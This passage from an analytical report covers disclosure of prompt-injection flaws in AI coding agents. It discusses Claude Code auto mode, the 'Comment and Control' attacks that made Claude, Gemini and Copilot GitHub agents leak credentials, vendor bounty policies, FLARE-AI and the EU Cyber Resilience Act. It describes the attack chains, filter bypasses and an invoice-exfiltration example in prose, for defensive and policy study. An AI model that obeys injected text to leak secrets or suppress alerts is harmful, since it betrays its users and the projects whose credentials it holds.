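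Windows users faced a similar problem with User Account Control. A critic told the security news site Threatpost that using it makes it feel like a security boundary, although technically it isn't one.

Anthropic did publish warnings. In March, it described auto mode as meant for people who were already skipping approvals, and as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checked every action. The August post still recommends that people review changes to critical production systems themselves. But the documentation also says that unattended work doesn't require isolation in auto mode, whereas it does when all checks are off. A reader could reasonably conclude that the classifier provides enough protection on its own.

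The reply is right about what a classifier can guarantee, but many users will make the assumption the objection describes. Anthropic could meet much of the objection without changing its position on the classifier by enabling isolation by default in auto mode. Some tasks would become less convenient, because work that needs the network or other parts of the computer often requires extra configuration.

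### Changes since August

Anthropic tightened the classifier's rules within a week of Rehberger's publication. Version 2.1.257, released on 1 September, stopped automatically approving certain requests for a cloud machine's credentials and some indirect ways of reaching outside computers. It also began asking the user before Claude's first attempt to read a file outside the project's working folders. The next day, version 2.1.259 added an option for unattended machines that denies any action that would otherwise need a person's approval. Anthropic didn't state in the release notes whether any of these changes would have stopped Rehberger's attacks.

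According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, unless a setting overrides this. Sessions start with manual approval in organisations configured to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

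The announcement appears at the top of the August post, which still gives the Trajectory Labs results from July. Anthropic notes there that the figures apply only to Claude Code. Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205, so its results cover neither the rules added in September nor the apps that adopted auto mode in October.

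## Three bug bounties without public advisories

In October 2025, two months before Cline added its issue-sorting agent, the security researcher Aonan Guan told Anthropic that a stranger's text on GitHub could make another Claude-based agent reveal its credentials. He then found, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, that the same approach worked on agents from Google and GitHub. All three companies paid bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, but none published an advisory or issued a CVE. Guan made the attack public as "Comment and Control" on 15 April 2026, 180 days after his first report.

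### Untrusted text, tools and secrets in one place

ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account of three agents that run in GitHub's automated workflows. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests (proposed code changes) for vulnerabilities. Google's Gemini CLI Action handles routine jobs such as responding to issues, and GitHub's Copilot agent writes code for issues assigned to it. All three read text that outsiders can write, and all three can run commands on a machine that holds the project's secrets, such as the API key billed for model use and the access token for its code.

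The hijacked agents wrote the credentials to GitHub itself, in a public comment, a workflow log or a file in a pull request. The attacker could read them there, so the attack needed no outside server.

Anthropic's action pasted the pull request's title into the prompt. It then started Claude with no tool restrictions and gave it every secret the action held. Claude ran the commands in the title and reported the credentials as a security finding. In Google's case, the injected text imitated a trusted section of the prompt, and Gemini posted its own key in a public comment.

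Copilot was better protected. GitHub removed secrets from the environment in which the agent's commands ran, scanned new code for credentials before publishing it, and limited the network connections the agent could make. But the commands could read secrets belonging to other programs on the same machine, and the scanner recognised credentials only in their usual format. The network rules had to allow GitHub, so the data left through a permitted service, as in EchoLeak. The attack needed someone to assign the issue to Copilot, but the instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so that person saw only a harmless request.

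The number of exposed projects is unknown. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows started by pull requests from outsiders' copies of a project, and this default applies to the trigger in Anthropic's example configuration. An outsider could therefore attack the Claude reviewer only in projects that had chosen a less strict configuration. Guan says such projects exist. The default doesn't cover workflows started by issues, which he used to attack Gemini.

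### How the vendors responded

The exact dates below come from Black & White Path, in *Prompt Injection Threat*, a summary of Guan's post.

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 17 October 2025 | 29 October 2025 | 8 February 2026 |
| Severity | CVSS 9.4 (critical) | Not published | No score published; at first "not a significant security risk" |
| Payment | $100 in November | $1,337 in January | $500 in March |
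| Repair | Blocked one command | Added instructions to the prompt | None confirmed |
| Documentation | New security warning | No change reported | No change reported |
| CVE or advisory by 15 April | None | None | None |

The only flaw with a published severity score earned the smallest payment, so the payments are a poor guide to severity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens and raised the score from 9.3 to 9.4 after learning that it could.

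Anthropic told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked the command he had used to find the credentials, but other commands can reveal the same information. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said the attack still worked in principle with different text, though he hadn't attempted a full bypass. Google gave Gemini new instructions but didn't change its tools.

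GitHub first said the problem was a known issue that it couldn't reproduce and closed the report as "informative", the label Anthropic later gave Rehberger's report on auto mode. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had designed the agent to prevent this kind of theft, and GitHub reopened the report. Black & White Path records a fix in March, but in the final reply that Guan quotes, GitHub described an "architectural limitation" and said only that it was exploring ways to restrict access further.

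### Later notices for related flaws

No vendor appears to have issued a CVE or advisory for Guan's three findings since April, although Google and Anthropic have published notices for other flaws in the same or closely related products.

Google published its advisory nine days after Guan's post. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces it, covering two faults in Gemini CLI and crediting other researchers. In automated workflows, the program trusted configuration files in whatever folder it was working on, so a file in a stranger's pull request could lead to code execution. In a mode that approves actions automatically, it also ignored the details of a project's list of permitted commands, so if the project had allowed one harmless command, a prompt injection could run any command.

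Two months later, the first fault received a CVE with a severity score of 10, in Google Cloud's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026). The record doesn't mention the second fault or prompt injection. Version 0.39.1 fixes both faults, so someone who upgraded because of the CVE would also be protected from the second without knowing about it.

Anthropic's notice concerned Claude Code Action, a general-purpose tool related to the security reviewer. On 5 June, Microsoft (2026) described how the action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted GitHub content. Anthropic's advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), followed on 10 June. It describes a configuration flaw in which the action loaded a list of tools from a stranger's pull request, which could let the stranger run code and steal secrets. The flaw's CVE entry, in OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*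 (2026), lists 1.0.74 as the first safe version.

That configuration flaw scored only 5.3, while the one Guan reported to Anthropic scored 9.4 and got no CVE, so severity doesn't explain which flaws Anthropic announced. Anthropic more likely announced the configuration flaw because it was a conventional mistake with a definite fix.

### Would a CVE have helped?

*Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, published by VibecodedThis, quotes Guan's complaint that without an advisory "those users may never know they are vulnerable — or under attack". The Next Web explains that some people run old versions of these tools and won't know to update if the vendor publishes nothing. It adds that vulnerability scanners look for catalogued identifiers, so they will miss a flaw that has none.

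Whether anyone can be running an old version depends on the product. GitHub maintains the Copilot agent, so customers have no version to choose. Google's action fetches the latest Gemini CLI unless a project specifies another version. Anthropic's reviewer has no numbered releases, and the example in *Claude Code Security Reviewer* uses the current code every time it runs. A project can also pin the reviewer to a past revision. Careful teams do this to avoid tampered updates like Cline's, but they also miss fixes.

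Scanners have similar gaps. They can compare a specified version of Gemini CLI with the catalogue, but they have nothing to compare for Copilot. A notice for Anthropic's reviewer would have to identify code revisions instead of version numbers. A version check also can't show whether a workflow reads strangers' text or has access to secrets, which determines whether the project is at risk.

Anthropic now warns in its instructions that the action should review only trusted pull requests, and recommends requiring a maintainer's approval before any outside contributor's pull request can start a workflow. The claim that nobody would know is therefore partly wrong in Anthropic's case. This helps new users, but existing users had little reason to reread the instructions, and an advisory would have been more likely to reach them.

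A notice is also useful to people who have nothing to install. Credentials stolen before a fix keep working until someone cancels them, as happened at Cline. Evidence of these attacks would often be in the customer's own comments, logs and pull requests, whereas most evidence of the Microsoft 365 Copilot leaks was on Microsoft's servers. GitHub's customers could have searched for suspicious issues and replaced their tokens if GitHub had told them to. Microsoft already issues CVEs for its hosted assistant, so the lack of a version number doesn't rule one out.

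The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that an update would solve the problem. Neither Anthropic's change nor Google's removed the weakness, so listing either as the fixed version would give users false confidence. A CVE record can omit a fixed version, as the one for MS-Agent did, but a scanner would then flag every copy indefinitely, and the owner could only change the configuration or remove the agent.

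A fix can require users to do more than install an update. Google told Gemini CLI users to review their workflows and decide which ones handle untrusted text, and warned that the new version, 0.39.1, might cause some workflows to fail silently. A scanner can prompt users to install that version, but users still have to review their workflows themselves.

### Bargury's objection

A year before Guan's post, Michael Bargury, who later recovered the deleted injection from Cline's project, published *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) on his site mbgsec. He argues that vendors are wrong to apply the usual disclosure process to individual prompt injections by asking researchers to report each successful prompt privately. In his view, blocking one prompt does little for users because another will work, often the same day. A vendor that then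 calls the problem fixed hides a risk it chose to accept when it gave the agent its powers.

Bargury would treat injections like malware. When someone finds a new malicious program, they publish its hash, a short fingerprint that lets others recognise the file, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system. Nobody claims that blocking one file has fixed malware. He likewise wants researchers to show successful injections publicly so that customers can judge what an agent might do if hijacked.

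Sharing prompt injections differs from sharing malware hashes because a hash identifies a malicious file without helping anyone make one, while the text of an injection is the attack itself. A hash of that text would be safe to share but nearly useless, since changing one word produces a different hash. Publishing the general technique and its effect avoids giving out the attack text, and much of the benefit Bargury wants doesn't depend on the exact words.

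In *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, Miessler argues that defenders benefit from knowing how real attacks work, and that imperfect controls are still worth having. He is answering the objection that publishing successful attacks only makes matters worse, because no patch exists and the possible variations are almost endless. His argument supports Bargury's case for publicity, though it doesn't show that a CVE is the right form for it.

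Anthropic's repair is a good example of what Bargury warned about, but his argument doesn't excuse the vendors' silence. He accepts private disclosure when a vendor has made a mistake in an agent's architecture (how its parts and permissions fit together), and Guan's reports were largely about architecture. If the vendor has accepted the risk as a trade-off, Bargury wants customers to be told sooner. By either standard, the vendors should have told customers something by the time the reports were closed.

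### Fixing and tracking the conventional links

The strongest reply to Bargury is that ordinary engineering can usually repair some links in an exploit chain. Even if nobody can guarantee that Claude will ignore an instruction in a title, Anthropic can give Claude only the tools a code review needs. The program that calls the model needs the key, but the commands the model runs don't, so the vendor can isolate those commands from the program.

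A CVE could then describe the conventional fault, such as giving an agent's commands access to secrets they don't need. It would list the affected versions and stay accurate when someone invents a new injection. The records for Gemini CLI and Claude Code Action already work this way. Copilot's failed filter would also qualify, because GitHub built it to keep secrets away from the agent's commands.

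Thacker (2025) similarly concludes in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that the flaw to fix is usually in the application's architecture. He would still add defensive instructions to the prompt because they help.

Vendors haven't always announced conventional flaws prominently either. SecurityWeek reports that Guan was unhappy with how Anthropic handled a flaw in Claude Code's network sandbox. The flaw could let a program connect to a forbidden host by disguising the host's name. It was present from 20 October 2025 until version 2.1.90 in April 2026. Anthropic fixed it quietly and closed Guan's report as a duplicate. The argument for a CVE applies here almost without qualification, because the flaw affected a known range of versions and an update removed it.

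Some prompt injections involve no conventional flaw that can be patched. Thacker roughly estimates that these make up 5% of cases. His example is an AI analyst that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write to the logs might make it ignore a real intrusion, and Thacker sees no remedy except having a person check every alert. Anthropic's security reviewer has the same weakness. A pull request that makes Claude report no problems could help malicious code get into a project, even if Claude has no access to secrets and can't run commands.

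## What AI vendors agree to receive as a vulnerability

A vendor's disclosure policy lists the products and kinds of flaw it accepts reports on, and often what it pays for them. The policy therefore determines whether a finding like Guan's counts as a vulnerability. An attack that combines prompt injection with a software flaw may or may not qualify, depending on which part of the attack the policy names.

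### The policies of 264 vendors

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied what AI vendors agree to receive as a vulnerability. They took product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research company, and merged the duplicates, which left 264 companies. They looked for each company's vulnerability disclosure policy in its security.txt file (a standard place for a website to give a security contact), on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and on its website.

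The researchers found a policy, or at least a security contact, for 168 of the 264 vendors. The other 96 (36%) had no public channel for reports. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant text of these 48 policies into 422 passages and labelled each by topic, such as an excluded type of flaw or a separate pay scale. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One researcher then labelled the rest.

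The study sorts all 264 vendors into three groups. The 46 proactive vendors say how to report AI flaws, though eight of them offer only a separate, unpaid channel. The 115 silent vendors accept security reports but don't mention AI. The remaining 103 are labeled restrictive, which makes them sound more hostile than they are. Only seven explicitly refuse AI reports, and the other 96 have no reporting channel. The counts don't quite add up, since the 46 proactive vendors and seven refusals imply 53 policies that mention AI, not the 48 reported.

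A vendor may still accept reports of AI flaws if its policy doesn't mention them. The policy of Cursor, a coding tool, doesn't mention AI flaws, but the company has patched one that let a prompt injection run code.

Archived copies of the policies showed 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and 2025. The first came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Seven companies made changes in 2023 and at least 20 in 2024. Piao and colleagues say the software company Asana accepted prompt injection reports in 2020, and give both March and June as the date. Both dates are almost certainly wrong, because the attack became publicly known only in September 2022. The error matters because the paper uses Asana as evidence that vendors responded faster to attacks on language models than to older AI attacks.

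The study compared the policies with academic research and with 320 incidents involving these vendors, taken from a public database that relies heavily on press reports. The abstract gives a count of 260 academic articles, while the method section describes 146 found by a literature search and 359 conference papers. Both the policies and the papers focused on technical attacks. Discrimination, toxic output and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such problems.

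This mismatch is weak evidence that vendors neglect security, because journalists notice offensive or false output, while a flaw that a vendor fixes quietly may never reach the database. The delay is better documented for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. Researchers published the first such attack in 2016, but no vendor put it in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

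### What the 71% counts

Piao and colleagues report that prompt injection is in scope 71% of the time. They counted how often the policies accept or exclude each kind of flaw. The policies mention prompt injection 14 times, and ten of those mentions put it in scope, so the 71% is a share of mentions rather than vendors. Even if each of the ten came from a different company, those companies would make up less than 4% of the 264. The figure also doesn't measure how many prompt injection reports vendors accept in practice.

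The count is more useful for comparing how policies treat different descriptions of a flaw.

| Flaw as the policy names it | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

No policy excluded the categories in the first two rows, which name a broken security rule, but policies differed on whether to exclude those in the next two, which name a method of attack. As reasons for exclusions, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five cited poor reproducibility, and two said they couldn't patch the problem.

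Google objects to jailbreak reports because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a sensible reason to treat jailbreaks differently from indirect prompt injection, where the attacker acts in someone else's session. Under Google's 2025 *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, attacks that tamper with a model's training data were similarly in scope only if the model's output changed the state of a victim's account or data.

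### One report under two policies

Suppose a researcher finds that an invoice emailed to a company can make its AI accounting assistant look up staff salaries and put them in the web address of an image. The application loads the image automatically, which sends the salaries to whoever wrote the invoice. The attack works in three of ten attempts.

The first vendor rewards reports of any flaw that lets an outsider read a customer's data. The reviewer only needs to establish that the salaries reached an outsider. The attack's success rate may affect the severity, but it doesn't make the report ineligible. The vendor's engineers then examine the whole chain, and may both block outside images and limit which files the assistant can open.

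The second vendor's policy covers flaws in its applications but excludes prompt injection and other unwanted model behaviour. Its reviewer sees an invoice that fooled a model and closes the report. The researcher could resubmit the same evidence under a new title, as an application that loads images from any address. This version is in scope, but a reviewer who judges it separately from the prompt injection might rate it as minor, because loading an image does no harm until something puts private data in the address.

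Anthropic's bounty program normally requires a separate report for each vulnerability, but it reduces this risk by letting researchers combine several in one report when they need the chain to demonstrate the impact.

### What the large vendors accept

OpenAI has the most specific rule for prompt injection. The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March accepts third-party injections that, at least 50% of the time, hijack a victim's agent and make it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. Jailbreaks are out of scope. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a maximum reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible findings that include clear recommendations.

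The invoice attack would fail this test because its success rate is 30%. Yet an attacker who sent ten invoices would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. The threshold is a reasonable way to limit the number of reports, but a poor measure of danger when an attacker can easily try again. The rule also sets no minimum number of trials. In five trials, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would have about a 32% chance of working at least three times and so appearing to qualify.

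An accepted report doesn't always lead to a public record. Under a policy published in November 2025, OpenAI generally assigns CVEs to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025). A leak in hosted ChatGPT could therefore earn a bounty without receiving a CVE.

Anthropic's bounty policy of 7 May 2026 doesn't name prompt injection, but it excludes "issues related to model content and responses", which a strict reader could apply to any injection. It requires reproducible steps and a working demonstration but sets no minimum success rate. Anthropic does treat data theft through injection as reportable, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, which covers a case where Rehberger made Claude upload private data to his own Anthropic account. The bounty policy would be clearer if it listed this kind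 of theft as reportable.

Two other clauses would affect a finding like Guan's. Flaws in GitHub actions count as "non-core" unless they affect more important products. A report that only leads Anthropic to document a risk may earn $100, the amount Guan received. Jailbreaks belong in a separate programme, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which requires participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

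Google's AI bounty program, announced in October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), defines its most serious category by an attack's effect. The category covers attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Prompt injection can qualify if it has such an effect. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two of Google's own examples: an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. SecurityWeek gives a top reward of $15,000 for stealing sensitive data from Google's flagship and standard products.

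Microsoft also assesses AI flaws separately. Piao and colleagues found that it publishes a severity table for AI systems and had changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor, mostly to refine how it grades and pays for reports. Microsoft gave CVEs to EchoLeak and SearchLeak, so it accepts that an injection can be a vulnerability when it steals data.

Vendors have a practical reason to demand proof. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its bounty for open-source software after a surge of automated submissions. Many were invalid, and Google had warned in March about AI-generated reports of nonexistent bugs, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Requiring a demonstrated effect filters out such reports without excluding prompt injection.

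### Legal protection for researchers

Testing someone else's system without permission can break the law, even if the tester means well. Many policies therefore include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI, but in only 18% of the others.

In a 2024 version of its security bounty rules, OpenAI promised safe harbor for good-faith research, including research on model behaviour that the bounty wouldn't reward. SecurityWeek reports that the newer safety bounty follows the security bounty's rules, with some additions. Anthropic likewise promises not to pursue legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy, but reserves the right to decide what counts as good faith.

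In return, both companies ask for control over when researchers publish. OpenAI's 2024 rules required researchers to keep their findings secret until the company gave permission, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Anthropic says it fully supports the right to publish but asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation, and its policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. Anyone who publishes on a fixed deadline, such as VulnCheck's 120 days, may have to miss it or lose the legal protection.

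The promise also binds only the company that makes it. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* doesn't cover third parties' systems, and OpenAI requires anyone testing connections between its agents and outside tools to obey the other companies' terms. Combined attacks often involve more than one company's systems. Guan's attack on Anthropic's code reviewer, for example, ran through GitHub, so Anthropic's permission alone wouldn't have covered every system involved. Researchers can reduce the legal risk by using their own accounts and test projects, but they can't always reproduce another company's service.

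### When the vendor says it works as designed

A vendor can also accept that a report is accurate but deny that it describes a flaw. The security company OX Security and Anthropic had such a dispute in 2026 over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic created for connecting agents to tools. In one MCP mode, the application that hosts the agent starts a tool as a program on the same machine, using a command from its configuration.

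OX Security argued that this design was unsafe because the official development kits would run the command they received. Outsiders who could influence an application's configuration could therefore gain remote code execution. OX Security wanted a restriction in the protocol's shared code to protect the many products built on it. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and that developers were responsible for checking what they passed to the kits.

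Anthropic has a good argument that the vulnerability is in the application that lets a stranger write the configuration, and that this application should get the CVE. The purpose of this mode is to start programs, and the kit can't determine which programs a particular developer needs. Anyone allowed to write the configuration can already run code, much like someone with access to a shell.

But calling the behaviour expected doesn't make it a good default. Many developers will make the same mistake if the shared code makes it easy. Safer defaults such as parameterised queries reduced SQL injection where developers adopted them. The kit could, for instance, refuse unfamiliar commands unless the developer had explicitly allowed them. This would inconvenience some developers and wouldn't stop every attack, since a permitted program can also do harm. Anthropic can reasonably decline to call the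 design a vulnerability and still make that change.

Anthropic's bounty policy makes a similar decision in advance. Claude Code has a mode that automatically accepts Claude's edits to files in the working folder, and other software on the machine may run those files. Anthropic says that the user who turns the mode on is responsible for this risk and that it doesn't count as a vulnerability. An injection that made Claude edit such a file could therefore run code without Anthropic treating it as a vulnerability. Stating this in the policy is at least fairer to researchers than telling them after they have done the work.

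### One report for several vendors

If Anthropic's answer on MCP stands, a researcher has to notify the maker of each affected application. Similarly, a researcher who finds a weakness shared by several models has to notify the developer of each one. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a single open-source form for reporting AI flaws to many organisations in *FLARE-AI*. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, which asked for between seven and 53 pieces of information. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and it was often hard to work out which flaws were in scope. Google's bounty, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three.

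The FLARE-AI form starts with three questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form blocks reports of such material and directs the person to the authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The answers to the other two questions determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

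A CVE entry mainly identifies a product, the affected versions and the weakness. A FLARE-AI report can also record who was harmed, which of the vendor's policies the behaviour may violate, how widespread the problem is, and when the reporter intends to publish. It can include session identifiers, which help the vendor find the conversation in its logs, and statistical evidence of how reliably the flaw appears. Such evidence would be useful for prompt injection, because CVSS leaves out its success rate. FLARE-AI reports cover more partly because they are meant to support an investigation, while a CVE entry serves as a public label.

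A report that follows the form can still be imprecise. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a problem occurred on a website, through an API or in another company's product. The paper's sample report lists the system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)", which leaves this unclear.

To report a flaw shared by several systems, the researcher selects each affected system. The software suggests the developers, coordinators and incident databases that should be notified, and the researcher chooses among them. The software then sends the report by email or directly into the recipients' systems, in a format their software can read. By default it keeps no copy, and the researcher can download the report without sending it to anyone.

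Sending a report to several vendors at once would save much repeated typing, but someone still has to coordinate a publication date. Otherwise, the first vendor to announce a fix could expose the other vendors' customers. CERT/CC already does this work, and FLARE-AI can include it as a recipient. Each vendor also needs evidence about its own products. Guan's three attacks used the same idea but exploited different details, so a single description wouldn't have let all three companies reproduce the problem.

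The proposal has had only limited testing. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, many of whom saw early prototypes. Security researchers used the form to report real flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints led to clearer terms and an "unknown" option for the affected model. These sessions couldn't show whether the form would lead people to report more flaws or vendors to fix them sooner, which the paper leaves to future work.

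Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI, but vendors would also have to change their rules before it could be useful for bounties. OpenAI's 2024 rules required researchers to communicate through its page on the Bugcrowd platform, and a report sent another way might not qualify for payment. Anthropic allows researchers to report similar flaws to other vendors, but asks them to get permission before telling third parties that a flaw exists in its own products. FLARE-AI plans to give incident databases only public information, but an early notice to a database could still break Anthropic's rule. Vendors would need to state who else a researcher may send a report to without losing the bounty or the safe harbor.

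Vendors would also need enough staff to read the reports. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, so each vendor would have to decide which reports fall within its scope. Researchers in the consultation warned that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested software that recognises similar ones. The need is more urgent than it was in 2025, because a flood of reports closed part of Google's bounty in October, and a form that sends one report to a dozen vendors could also send them all an invented bug.

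## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and the time left to patch

AI vendors decide which reports their bounty programmes accept, but EU law requires them to tell the authorities about vulnerabilities that attackers are already using. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a regulation on the security of hardware and software, has required this of manufacturers since 11 September 2026. The first report is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer learning of the attack. Attackers have sometimes exploited a flaw less than 24 hours after it or its fix became public.

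### What manufacturers must report

The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, even free of charge. It must report any "actively exploited vulnerability", meaning one that a malicious actor has, on reliable evidence, exploited in a system without the owner's permission. Flaws that researchers discover through good-faith testing don't count as actively exploited. On the published evidence, EchoLeak, SearchLeak and Guan's GitHub findings would not have required a report.

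The manufacturer must also report severe incidents affecting a product's security. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, give the example of an attacker putting malicious code into the channel that delivers updates. An attack like the one on Cline would probably qualify as a severe incident today, regardless of how the attacker got in.

Manufacturers file both kinds of report on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to ENISA and to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment. That team shares it with the CSIRTs of the other countries where the product is available.

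| Due | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Early warning naming the product | Early warning, including whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act |
| Within 72 hours of becoming aware | General nature of the flaw and the exploit, and what users can do | General nature of the incident, a first assessment, and what users can do |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or mitigation: severity, impact and details of the repair | Within a month of the 72-hour report: severity, impact and likely cause |

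The reporting form in ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* makes the CVE identifier optional, so a vendor can't avoid the duty by not issuing one.

The reports aren't public, but the manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer is too slow, the CSIRT may inform them instead. Once a fix or mitigation exists, ENISA adds the flaw to a European vulnerability database, in agreement with the manufacturer.

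Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to repair vulnerabilities "without delay", test their products regularly, run a disclosure policy and provide free security updates, usually for at least five years. According to the law firm Freshfields, what counts as adequate vulnerability management depends on the risk. These duties mainly affect products placed on the market from that December date, but the reporting duty already covers older ones.

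One of the later duties bears on the disputes over missing advisories. After releasing a security update, a manufacturer will have to publish a description of the flaw it fixed, the flaw's severity and the products affected. It may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update, but it can't leave the flaw undisclosed indefinitely, as Anthropic did with the flaw in Claude Code's sandbox. It is less clear whether a server-side fix counts as an update "made available".

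*AI in every product*, a guide by the law firm CMS, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover. The article on fines isn't among the provisions that took effect early, so on a literal reading, fines for late reports would not start until December 2027.

### A coding agent, a framework and a hosted assistant

An installed coding agent is software that a company supplies to users, so it is clearly a product under the Act. The product also includes any remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. Claude Code can't work without a model, so the model on Anthropic's servers is probably part of the product. If an agent calls another company's model, that model is probably not part of the manufacturer's product. But the manufacturer would still have to report an exploited flaw in how its own program handled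 the model's output.

An open-source framework may be exempt from the Act. The Act covers free and open-source software only when someone supplies it commercially, and it covers a component meant for other companies' products only if the original maker monetises it. Regular releases or donations from manufacturers don't by themselves make the supply commercial. A framework that leads developers to its maker's paid cloud services is a borderline case, because under the recitals, providing a platform to monetise other services is a sign of commercial activity.

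The Act also has lighter rules for open-source stewards, such as foundations that support a project over the long term. They will have to report exploited flaws in projects they help develop, but only from December 2027, when the article containing this duty starts to apply. ENISA's August FAQ listed stewards alongside manufacturers without mentioning the later date. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* now says stewards will report "once applicable".

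Even if the framework's maker is exempt, a company that sells an application built on it counts as a manufacturer. The law firm Lewis Silkin says manufacturers must report an exploited flaw in a component if attackers can exploit it in the finished product. A commercial application built on Semantic Kernel, such as a hotel-search agent, would meet that condition if it used the vulnerable filter, but not otherwise.

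A purely hosted assistant is generally outside the Act. The recitals assign online software services to another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, which has its own reporting rules. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the European Commission's July 2026 guidance counts a downloaded app as a product, but not software that users only access remotely. Many AI companies offer the same assistant on a website and in a phone app. If the app depends on the company's servers, an exploited flaw in those servers could be reportable under the Act, although the same flaw would not be if the company offered only the website.

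The guidance isn't binding, but the authorities are likely to use it to interpret the rules consistently, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026).

### Does a successful prompt injection count?

Neither the Act nor ENISA's FAQ mentions prompt injection. But the Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and a model's tendency to follow instructions in untrusted text is at least a susceptibility. If a malicious actor exploited it without the system owner's permission, for example by using an injection to make an agent send out private files, then on a plain reading the manufacturer would have to report the vulnerability once it had reliable evidence of the exploitation.

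Many other events that people call prompt injection would not qualify. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot in their own session hasn't necessarily harmed anyone else. An instruction hidden on a web page isn't enough either, unless there is evidence that an agent followed it.

The Act's definition of a vulnerability covers more than flaws and doesn't depend on what the vendor promised. A vendor might still argue that its product had no vulnerability because the model behaved as expected, or because the documentation warned that a safeguard wasn't a security boundary. The recitals give this argument some support, since they describe exploitation as a malicious actor using a "flaw".

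A better argument for a narrow reading is that the 2027 rules require products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Vendors know that every agent that reads strangers' text is susceptible to injection to some degree. If that general susceptibility counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, a strict reading of this requirement would ban such agents. The Act leaves room to avoid this, because the requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment and applies only "where applicable". Still, regulators have a reason to look for a more specific fault. According to CMS, the vulnerability in products that use commercial models typically arises in the integration rather than in the model.

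Specific reports would also be more useful. ENISA requires only one notification for each exploited vulnerability. If a vendor described the vulnerability as "prompt injection", it could report it once and treat every later attack as exploiting the same vulnerability. If it instead reported a missing permission check or an open relay, other manufacturers would know what to look for.

It may take time to establish that an injection succeeded. An agent that sends a file to an unfamiliar address may have followed a stranger's text or its user's request, and only the session's records might show which. Under the Commission's guidance, the reporting period starts when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). A customer's complaint or a press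 report can prompt that assessment.

### The first months of reporting

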